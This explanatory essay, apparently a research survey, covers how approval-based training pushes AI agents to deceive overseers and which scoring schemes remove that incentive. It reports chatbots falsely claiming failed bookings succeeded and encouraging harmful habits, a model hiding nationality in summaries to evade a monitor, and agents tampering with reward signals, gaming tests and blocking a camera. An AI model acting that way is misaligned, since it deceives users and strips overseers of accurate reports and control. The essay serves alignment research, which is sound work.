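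They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The figures in the table therefore still describe those models, which fooled people who had the passage in front of them. The figures are much weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would normally give the reward model the information it needs. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the question-answering runs were an extreme case in which the reward model could not check whether answers were correct, so answers could earn reward only for how they looked.

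This criticism applies less to the programming result, since passing two tests has some connection with being correct. But roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code. If so, the programs became hard to read partly because of the length limit, which is unrelated to what evaluators approve of.

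### Approval from users

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but users often reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might do with that information. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

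One setting is close to the database example. The chatbot tries to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. With training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot for support with personal problems. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and their background descriptions hinted at this. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. The highest possible score required treating the two groups differently. An average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

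Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Filtering:** another language model removed harmful-looking conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead.
- **Safety data:** they mixed in examples from existing safety datasets, up to 75% of the total. In the support setting this did little to reduce the harmful advice, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

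The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although their training had not involved written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence for or against intent. The change in behaviour is much clearer, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

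Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they had designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable ratings, but not how common such ratings are. The conversations were also short, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting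 flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and it promised to add one. Since OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

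Developers now report on such behaviour more regularly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less flattery than in Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. Such reasoning can accompany honest work, so it doesn't establish that the model misled a grader. OpenAI also warns in the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The outside evaluator Apollo Research, quoted by the news site Transformer, thought the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence because the model so often recognised tests.

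### Flattery without approval

A model may also flatter people because it has read a lot of flattering text. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and finally on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery after each stage in three families of open models, using three tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. After the imitation stage, models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training.

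*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five lineages and found different results for two kinds of sycophancy. If a prompt contained a claim about the right answer, even base models leaned towards it, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answer. Every later version gave way more often than its base model, even on questions where the two had been equally sure.

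This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that base models abandoned correct answers more often than later versions did. But Yang and colleagues used a series of objections that escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a plain objection with no evidence. Giving way to an apparent citation may be a reasonable response to evidence, whereas giving way to bare displeasure looks more like an attempt to please. Yao and colleagues found this second behavior even in versions that had only imitated example answers, so preference training cannot be its only source.

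Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why preference training might matter a great deal for one model and very little for another. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in a share *p* of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer *d* points above every correction. Under their model of training, the new share is

*p*·e^(β*d*) / (*p*·e^(β*d*) + 1 − *p*),

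where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, weak training (β = 0.2) raises the share from 30% to 32%, and strong training (β = 4) raises it to 76%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% even with strong training. If the reward model prefers corrections, *d* is negative and the share falls.

Training can amplify a preference for agreement only if the ratings already contain one. Shapira and colleagues report that reward models often favoured agreement in their experiments, and that models' behaviour shifted as a result in every configuration they considered. A different way of giving approval would remove the reward for flattery, but a model that learned to flatter by imitation could keep doing so.

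### Ratings after a simulated outcome

If ratings reward false hopes, the evaluator could wait to give a rating until she knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises shoppers and can see product features that the customer can't. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution may be pleased to hear that one is available, even if none of the models on sale has it.

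Their measure of true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the feature she needs. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, with higher scores the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option. When they trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. *Machine Bullshit (2025)* reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction rating, but on the paper's Marketplace benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading statements that were literally true.

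In Liang and colleagues' alternative, a language model simulates the customer's purchase and its outcome, and the evaluator gives her rating after seeing both. The simulator bases the outcome on the facts about the product, not on the chatbot's claims. A false claim can still persuade the simulated customer to buy the television, but it doesn't change how good the television turns out to be. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot's answer doesn't affect them, so the chatbot has no incentive to try to distort them.

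They compared the two chatbots in a study with 200 people:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. The study covered single purchases, and Liang and colleagues expect outcomes that unfold over many stages to be harder to simulate. The ratings used in training came from a language model. On a general test of flattery, where lower scores are better, the score improved only slightly, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667.

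This method appears to contradict MONA, a training method in which the reward for a step must not depend on what the step led to. The best time to evaluate an action depends on what the agent can change. The shopping chatbot can mislead a customer about a television's resolution but cannot change the resolution, so seeing the outcome corrects her belief. The database agent can alter the log, so an overseer who waits for the log gives the agent an opportunity to deceive her.

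Outcomes can also change how people feel about the advice that led to them. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, users who were unsure about a harmful activity could try it, enjoy it at first and then rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try the activity. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows how feedback given after an event can reward an agent for causing it.

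Liang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their evaluator sees simulated consequences before any real ones occur. An agent cannot raise its score by tampering with what happens later, provided the simulator does not rely on the agent's account of the facts.

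## What does a fixed earlier standpoint remove?

Liang and colleagues moved the rating to just after a simulated purchase. Policy-level approval moves it to before the agent does anything at all. If *P*₀ stands for the overseer's beliefs at that time and *U*₀ for her values, her score for a policy π is

*S*(π) = Σ_s *P*₀(*s* | π) · *U*₀(*s*).

Each *s* is one way events could unfold. She multiplies its value by the probability she gives it if the agent follows π, and adds up the results.

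For the database agent, a policy of reporting losses scores 9.2 and a policy of hiding them scores 8. A later overseer who understood the policy also gave averages of 9.2 and 8, but the agent still hid its losses because a clean log got it a higher score the next morning. Under policy-level approval, the agent gets no score the next morning. Reporting losses adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to the policy's score and hiding them adds nothing, so the highest-scoring policy leaves the log unaltered.

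This holds whatever the overseer thinks the risk is. If she puts it at *p*, reporting scores 6*p* higher than hiding. The agent's own estimate does not enter the score, so an agent that privately puts the risk at 60% has nothing to gain from hiding, although it did when a later overseer was going to learn from its reports.

The overseer does need to give each policy a number. If she only passed every policy worth at least 9, a policy that hid one loss in six would also pass, since 9.2 − 1.2/6 = 9. Hiding those losses would neither help nor hurt the agent.

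*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a theoretical paper on how misaligned agents come to cause disasters, evaluates policies by the beliefs of the designer or a third party rather than the agent's own. If the designer gives the agent a prior, that prior is part of the algorithm that produces the policy, and so part of what needs evaluating.

### Choosing one response or the whole policy

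Demski's formula in *Policy Alignment* is close to *S* but decides less at a time. It says what a robot should do in one epistemic state *e*, meaning one state of knowledge:

*R*(*e*) = argmax_a Σ_s *P*_H(*s* | *R*(*e*) = *a*) · *U*_H(*s*).

*P*_H and *U*_H are the human's probabilities and values, and *R*(*e*) = *a* means that the robot takes action *a* when it is in state *e*. The human judges how well she expects things to go if the robot responds to *e* with *a*, without assuming that *e* has happened. If *e* is the discovery of missing records, she still gives a loss a probability of 0.2, and she compares 9.2 with 8.

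Here she would reach the same answer even if she assumed a loss, because 6 is more than 0. She is protected in this example because she uses her own earlier values and looks past the log to the records. Refusing to update on *e* matters only when the response to one observation affects what happens after another.

Suppose the agent can report losses by ticket or by email, and that half of all losses happen at weekends. The colleague who restores records follows a channel if all the reports come through it, but misses the reports if they are split between the two. A loss reported by ticket is worth 6 and one reported by email, which is slower, is worth 4. The scores are 9.2 for tickets only, 8.8 for emails only and 8 for a mixture. If the overseer expects the agent to use email on weekdays, Demski's formula selects email at weekends too, since a mixture would score lower. The same holds with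 weekdays and weekends swapped. Choosing the whole policy at once gives tickets only, which has the highest score.

Demski says he will somewhat ignore this distinction. Decision theorists who work on updateless agents take it more seriously, and *UDT1.01*, an introduction to the subject, compares the agent's situations to players in a game who all receive the same payoff. Even such players can get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, because no player can improve it alone. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalizes the remedy. Before any input arrives, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the best one, which it then uses to look up its output.

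The drawback is the number of policies. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits, so an overseer can score only a few candidates, or compact descriptions of them.

### Two paths from later beliefs to the score

If the overseer scores acts as she goes along, the agent can benefit from her later beliefs in two ways:

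```
agent's ───► later overseer's ─────── scoring path ────────► score
conduct      beliefs                                           ▲
                │                                              │
                └─ decision path ─► her decisions ─► outcomes ─┘
```

The overseer's beliefs can change the number she gives (the scoring path) or what she does, and therefore the outcome (the decision path). A fixed standpoint removes the scoring path, because *P*₀ and *U*₀ don't change. The decision path remains, since the earlier overseer has to predict what her later self will believe and do as a result in order to forecast what will happen under a policy.

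An honest report is useful only if the later overseer acts on it, so honest reporting depends on the decision path. The agent therefore still has a control incentive over her later beliefs, in this example to make them accurate. In other cases, the earlier overseer may prefer what her later self would do if misled.

The same split appears in agents that can alter their own reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes an agent that simulates the futures under different policies and evaluates them with its current or initial reward function, so rewriting the function earns no extra reward. However, the function also steers the agent's later actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that an agent that takes this into account may want to preserve its current function. In the paper's example, an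 agent rewarded for gathering rocks avoids its user and leaves the reward settings alone so that it keeps gathering rocks.

### The routes that close

Cutting the scoring path makes several tactics pointless, including hiding a bad result and delaying a report. Suppose a loss happens on Thursday and the overseer rates the agent's work on Friday. If the agent waited until Monday to report the loss, it would get Friday's rating with a clean record. If the delay makes the repair harder, so that it is worth 5, a policy of waiting scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 from the earlier standpoint, and a policy of reporting at once scores 9.2.

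The agent might also justify itself afterwards, for instance by writing a memo arguing that the missing records hardly mattered. A persuasive memo could lead the later overseer to rate a repaired loss at 8. The earlier overseer still values it at 6, and she may deduct something for the time spent reading the memo. But she would approve of an explanation that helped the colleague restore the right records first, because that would improve the outcome.

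Flattery before a rating fails for the same reason. Praising the overseer's decision to replace the old database might put her in a generous mood, but her earlier self has already given the score. If she enjoys praise for its own sake, she can count that enjoyment in *U*₀, and the agent will praise her as much as her earlier self wanted.

Shifting the overseer's standards takes longer and can pay much more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values each conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. After seeing one he becomes a believer, and from then on he values each at 100. Over three steps, the totals depend on whose standards the system uses:

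| Standards used for every step | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |

Leaving Bob alone is better only by his starting standards, and those are not always the right ones to use. If Bob believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the same rule would keep him supplied with them even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues conclude that scoring by initial preferences removes the "direct" incentive to influence someone but leaves other incentives. The decision path is one source of those other incentives.

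### No reason to manipulate, and a reason not to

An agent that gains nothing from deceiving its overseer may still deceive her. Suppose the company has no backup, so a loss is worth 0 whether or not anybody learns of it. Reporting and hiding then both score 8. If deleting the log entries saved a little disk space, and the overseer valued disk space at all, the agent would delete them. She can give the agent a reason to be honest by putting a value on knowing about losses, but she has to do that before she scores the policy.

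*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes agents built around this distinction. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, as a person's political beliefs might be. The agents calculate the reward an action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default behaviour. They therefore have no incentive to control that part, which is different from trying to keep it unchanged.

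In a small example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path gives a reward of 1, and the short path gives 10, but only if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. Farquhar and colleagues' agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. When they made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, since the person was already in the water.

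Treating the later overseer's beliefs as delicate removes more incentives than a fixed standpoint does. Suppose the designers of the database agent did this, with an untouched log as the default. The agent would then score every action as if she had read the untouched log and sent for the backup, so it would score deleting the entries the same as leaving them. This removes the incentive to inform her along with the incentive to deceive her, whereas policy-level approval keeps the incentive to inform her wherever she expects the information to be useful.

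Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agents can still cause harm as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it, and they consider stability hard to prove.

### What the overseer looks at

Oesterheld's model of approval helps explain why an early score resists tampering. He originally used it to study a different question, which decision theory an approval-seeking agent ends up following when the agent and its overseer use different ones.

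His test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, so taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter. The boxes are already filled, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone.

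If the overseer sees the money and scores the agent on it, her decision theory makes no difference. The agent maximises its expected winnings according to its own theory, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes two. If she sees only the choice, she has to estimate the winnings from it, so the score depends on her theory. An evidential overseer gives a higher score for taking one box, and even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score.

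In Oesterheld's model, the score depends on the agent's action and, separately, on the overseer's observation of the world. In the database example that observation is the log, so she learns how the migration went from something the agent can tamper with. Oesterheld assumes that the overseer sees the action and knows everything the agent knows, so the agent can't fool her, but the database overseer doesn't see the deletion or know about the loss.

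If designers want the overseer's decision theory to govern, Oesterheld advises having her assign rewards before she makes new observations of the world. He notes that this makes rewards less accurate and may slow learning. It also keeps the log from affecting the score. His "action" can also be a whole policy, in which case his advice amounts to policy-level approval. His assumption about knowledge is easier to meet in that case, because the agent has not yet discovered anything it could keep from her.

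The agent also inherits any flaws in the overseer's reasoning. If she evaluates policies by a bad decision theory, the agent will follow that theory, however well the agent might have reasoned on its own.

### Can an agent influence a judgment already made?

An evidential reasoner might object that a decision can still have some effect on a past judgment. *UDT1.01* uses "retrocausal effects" for the effects of a decision on earlier events when somebody predicted that decision. In its example, a driver gives a hitchhiker stranded in the desert a lift only if she predicts that he will pay her $10,000 in town. He pays after the rescue, but only people who would pay get rescued.

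Suppose the database overseer can't read the agent's policy and has to predict it. She gives 9.2 if she expects the agent to report a loss and 8 if she expects it to hide one, and her predictions are right 90% of the time. After a loss, an evidential agent reasons that if it reports, she probably predicted this, so its expected score is 0.9 × 9.2 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.08. If it hides the loss, its expected score is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9.2 = 8.12. It therefore reports. A causal agent sees that the score is already settled, so it is indifferent between reporting the loss and hiding it.

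The evidential agent's "influence" on the overseer is not manipulation. The agent gets a better score by being one that reports losses, which is what she wanted to reward, and she would not object if she understood its reasoning. The agent could exploit her prediction only if she based it on something other than the agent's later conduct, such as a period of good behaviour during testing.

The incentive to manipulate the overseer does not arise if she scores every candidate policy before the agent carries one out. The agent can choose among the policies but can't change their scores.

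### The agent's wasted knowledge

Holding to an earlier standpoint can mean accepting a known loss. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov imagines that Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails and now asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just loses $100, but an updateless agent still pays because it judges the policy from before the toss.

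Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the AI has stored and the human doesn't know. The digit is as uncertain to her as a coin toss, so she wants the AI to pay. An AI that pursued her values using its own beliefs would refuse, because it already knows it is on the losing side.

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who also raised the lottery objection, thought refusing was the right behaviour. In his view, an AI that knows its owner will lose money should protect her, and ignoring that knowledge would waste it. He suggested that Demski's examples only showed value-learning agents that were bad at maximising the right values.

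Demski conceded that his example would not persuade anyone who thinks one should refuse to pay in such cases, and offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take it all. The AI's mathematical knowledge already includes a proof of what Omega does. If the AI relies on this proof, it treats the sum as fixed and takes all of it, so it gets $10. The human doesn't have the proof, and if she expects Omega's prediction to match what the AI does, she prefers a policy of taking half, which earns $500. Shah answered that a value-learning agent with a good decision theory could also get the $500, provided the proof was not built into its prior.

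Shah's objection is strongest where the knowledge has nothing to do with predictors, as with the lottery numbers. Demski replies to that case that the owner will approve of using knowledge she has reason to trust. The same reply applies to algorithms she trusts more than her own judgment. The database agent might discover that the backup is corrupt. If its owner trusts its checks, she will have approved a policy of calling in a data recovery firm when they find a corrupt backup.

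If the overseer doesn't trust the source of the agent's knowledge, that knowledge goes unused. Demski defends this by arguing that people would have no grounds for relying on an AI whose beliefs happened to be exactly right unless it could explain why they were right, and that they might sensibly want to shut it down. His argument doesn't help an overseer who distrusts a reliable source. She loses what the agent could have done for her, and persuading her later wouldn't change this, because her later opinion doesn't count.

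### Training an agent this way

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on a person's advance score for its whole policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble even with a simpler arrangement, in which the later overseer knows the agent's policy and takes it into account. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest value. It proves that if such an agent keeps exploring, learns accurate values and settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that no other action would do better given that the agent follows the policy.

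In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent earns 10 by always taking one box and 5 by always taking two. But whichever policy it follows, it earns 5 more on a particular occasion by taking two boxes, so taking two is the only policy it can settle on. Similarly, in the database agent's case, a learner of this kind can settle only on hiding losses, even though reporting them earns more on average.

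Fixing the values at *U*₀ removes the trap, since a reported loss is then worth 6 and a hidden one 0 whatever anybody expects. But somebody has to know that a loss occurred to reward the agent correctly. Developers can know this in a simulation, where they cause the losses themselves. The agents in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* would similarly evaluate simulated futures with an unchanged reward function. A policy trained like this would be only as good as the simulation, including its model of what the later overseer will do.

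The closest experiment may be one by Farquhar and colleagues, who simulated a population of systems that recommend articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and copies of the most successful systems periodically replaced the least successful. This favoured systems that made their users more predictable. In one variant, the researchers judged each system's success as if its users still had their original preferences. Preferences then drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained because, in the simulation, even a system that picked articles at random changed what its users liked.

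## Does approving each act in advance work as well?

Under policy-level approval, the overseer judges in advance, and she judges a whole policy instead of a single act. If judging in advance is enough to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate her, she could score each act just before the agent carries it out, and she would not have to rank policies that cover every possible observation.

The database agent shows why approval in advance might work. Suppose that after a loss it has to propose its next act and wait for a score. It can propose to delete the log entries or to report the loss. If the overseer understands both proposals, she prefers the report. The agent hasn't deleted the entries yet, so a clean log can't mislead her. But only the agent knows about the loss, and she may approve the deletion if the agent describes it as clearing temporary files.

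### The present human as judge

The idea grew out of research on wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its source of reward instead of doing its task. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard problem.

The easy problem is that an agent may rewrite the program that calculates its reward. The remedy is to evaluate plans with the current program.

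In the hard problem, the agent has to maximise how much a human likes something, and it can usually increase that by manipulating the human. Demski presents Christiano's approval-directed agents as the corresponding solution, in which the human takes the place of the program. He leaves open whether to trust the model of the human's judgments that the agent has to learn, and whether an agent that seeks approval only for its next action can keep up with agents that plan ahead. In the discussion under the post, he suspects it would be better to ask what a human would want the agent to do in a situation, which is a question about a policy. The agent would then have to explain its possible states of mind in terms a human can understand, which he calls a big problem.

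Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects the methods Christiano proposed for building such agents but thinks the idea itself may be worth saving. If the current human evaluates plans, a plan to brainwash her scores badly because she has not been brainwashed yet.

Byrnes finds the same arrangement in human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and would love to have his approval. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would then be impressed with him. But as soon as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes Alex dislike the plan, although other motives may still outweigh his dislike. Byrnes takes the example to show that the arrangement is compatible with a powerful general intelligence.

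He then restates Demski's two questions as practical difficulties:

- **Replacing the human:** a useful AI might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, expressed in terms no person can read. A learned substitute has to do the judging, and it may come apart from the person it imitates.
- **Limited knowledge:** the substitute knows only what the person knows. If the AI wonders whether to explore some exotic branch of nanotechnology, a judge who has never heard of it can't say whether the plan is good.

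Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a solution for either. The analogy also relies on a judge who lives in the present. If Hugh came to care less about honesty, Alex's picture of him would probably change too, and the imagined Hugh would start to accept plans that once appalled him.

### Scoring an action the agent may not take

Having a person approve every action before it happens would be slow. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, look for a way to get the same protection when the score arrives late, after the agent has had a chance to tamper with it. At each step:

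1. The agent draws an action from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It separately draws a second action from the same policy and asks the overseer about that one.
3. The score comes back, possibly distorted by what the agent has just done.
4. Training uses the score to make the second action more or less likely.

Suppose the agent can work or tamper, and currently does each half of the time. The overseer's true scores are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. If the agent is scored on the action it actually took, it gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the action it asks about is drawn separately from the action it takes, it has tampered half of the time whichever action it asks about. The average score is then 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for working and 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 for tampering. Both averages are 5 too high, so the difference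 between them is still right, and the agent learns to work.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Write *k* for the action the agent asks about, δ(*k*) for its true score, *c* for the distortion and *g*(*k*) for the change to the policy that makes *k* more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) · *g*(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) · *g*(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[*g*(*k*)].

The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws its two actions independently. The average of *g*(*k*) is zero because no change can make every action more likely at once, so the distortion drops out.

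Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent receives its scores through pairs of movable blocks. The distance between the blocks in a pair encodes a number, so the agent can change a score by pushing a block. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, with no attempt to penalise tampering. The researchers used two standard learning methods: Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, and a policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

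| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
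| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to escape notice by moving the blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of the next action, before decoupling was added. Those agents threw the blocks around when they came across them but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining block-moving. The 6% in the last two rows is probably accidental, because an agent that cannot tamper with its rewards gains nothing by moving blocks.

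The proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own scores. If tampering adds 10 to the score only when the question is about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability *q*, then tampering scores 10*q* on average and working scores 1. Training favours tampering once *q* exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold if such actions are rare.

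Such cases may not be rare with a human overseer. An agent that sends her flattering memos may teach her to enjoy them, so that she gives a higher score to sending more, while her scores for other acts stay the same.

### Myopic agents and far-sighted approval

Scoring acts in advance doesn't protect an overseer from an agent that cares about its later scores. Suppose sending a slanted weekly summary lowers the agent's score by 1 point today but makes the overseer more generous, so that each of the agent's next five acts scores 1 point more. An agent that maximises its total score gains 4 points by sending the summary, even though the overseer scores every act beforehand. A myopic agent, which maximises only the approval of its present act, doesn't send the summary because it would lose a point.

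The MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues therefore combines early scoring with myopia. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions for their immediate reward plus the expected total of later rewards. In state *s*, a MONA agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*r*^I(*s*, *a*) + *r*^A(*s*, *a*).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what follows, of how much the action improves future prospects. Any planning ahead has to come from that estimate, so the agent learns long-term strategies only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

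The paper's main theorem uses a test for control incentives that Everitt and colleagues proved, based on whether a path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path runs from the present action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the agent doesn't choose its present action to maximise later rewards, so it has a control incentive over the present state and rewards but not over later ones.

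An overseer's approval of the present act is one of those present rewards. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think the action will turn out well. They suggest letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it. This would help her judge unfamiliar plans, but they warn that it also makes this kind of deception more likely. Under MONA, the overseer would approve the database agent's "temporary files" if she believed the description.

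In the first of three experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA did better on those separate tests, though it earned less measured reward.

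In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

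The ordinary model scored above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her to an English teacher with the same finances, the model emphasised how little money she had left. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance.

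The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent earned a point for each box, so it could score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent, which looked one step ahead, did not.

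In the two language-model experiments, the ordinary model and the MONA model received the same scores for each step. The ordinary model's tests were scored before it wrote any program, but it still wrote easy tests because they raised its next score. Early judgment prevented this manipulation only when the agent didn't optimize for later scores. Policy-level approval doesn't need a myopic agent, because there is no later score to optimize for.

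MONA also has a drawback, because the agent's performance depends on its overseer's judgement. If the overseer's estimates are exactly right, the myopic agent acts optimally, and if they equal what an expert could achieve from each point onwards, it does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct.

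### Approval from a learned model

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asked what happens when the approval comes from a learned model instead. His model had two classifiers. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to cheating. The approval the agent received was the difference between the two predictions.

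| Agent | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (original results) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

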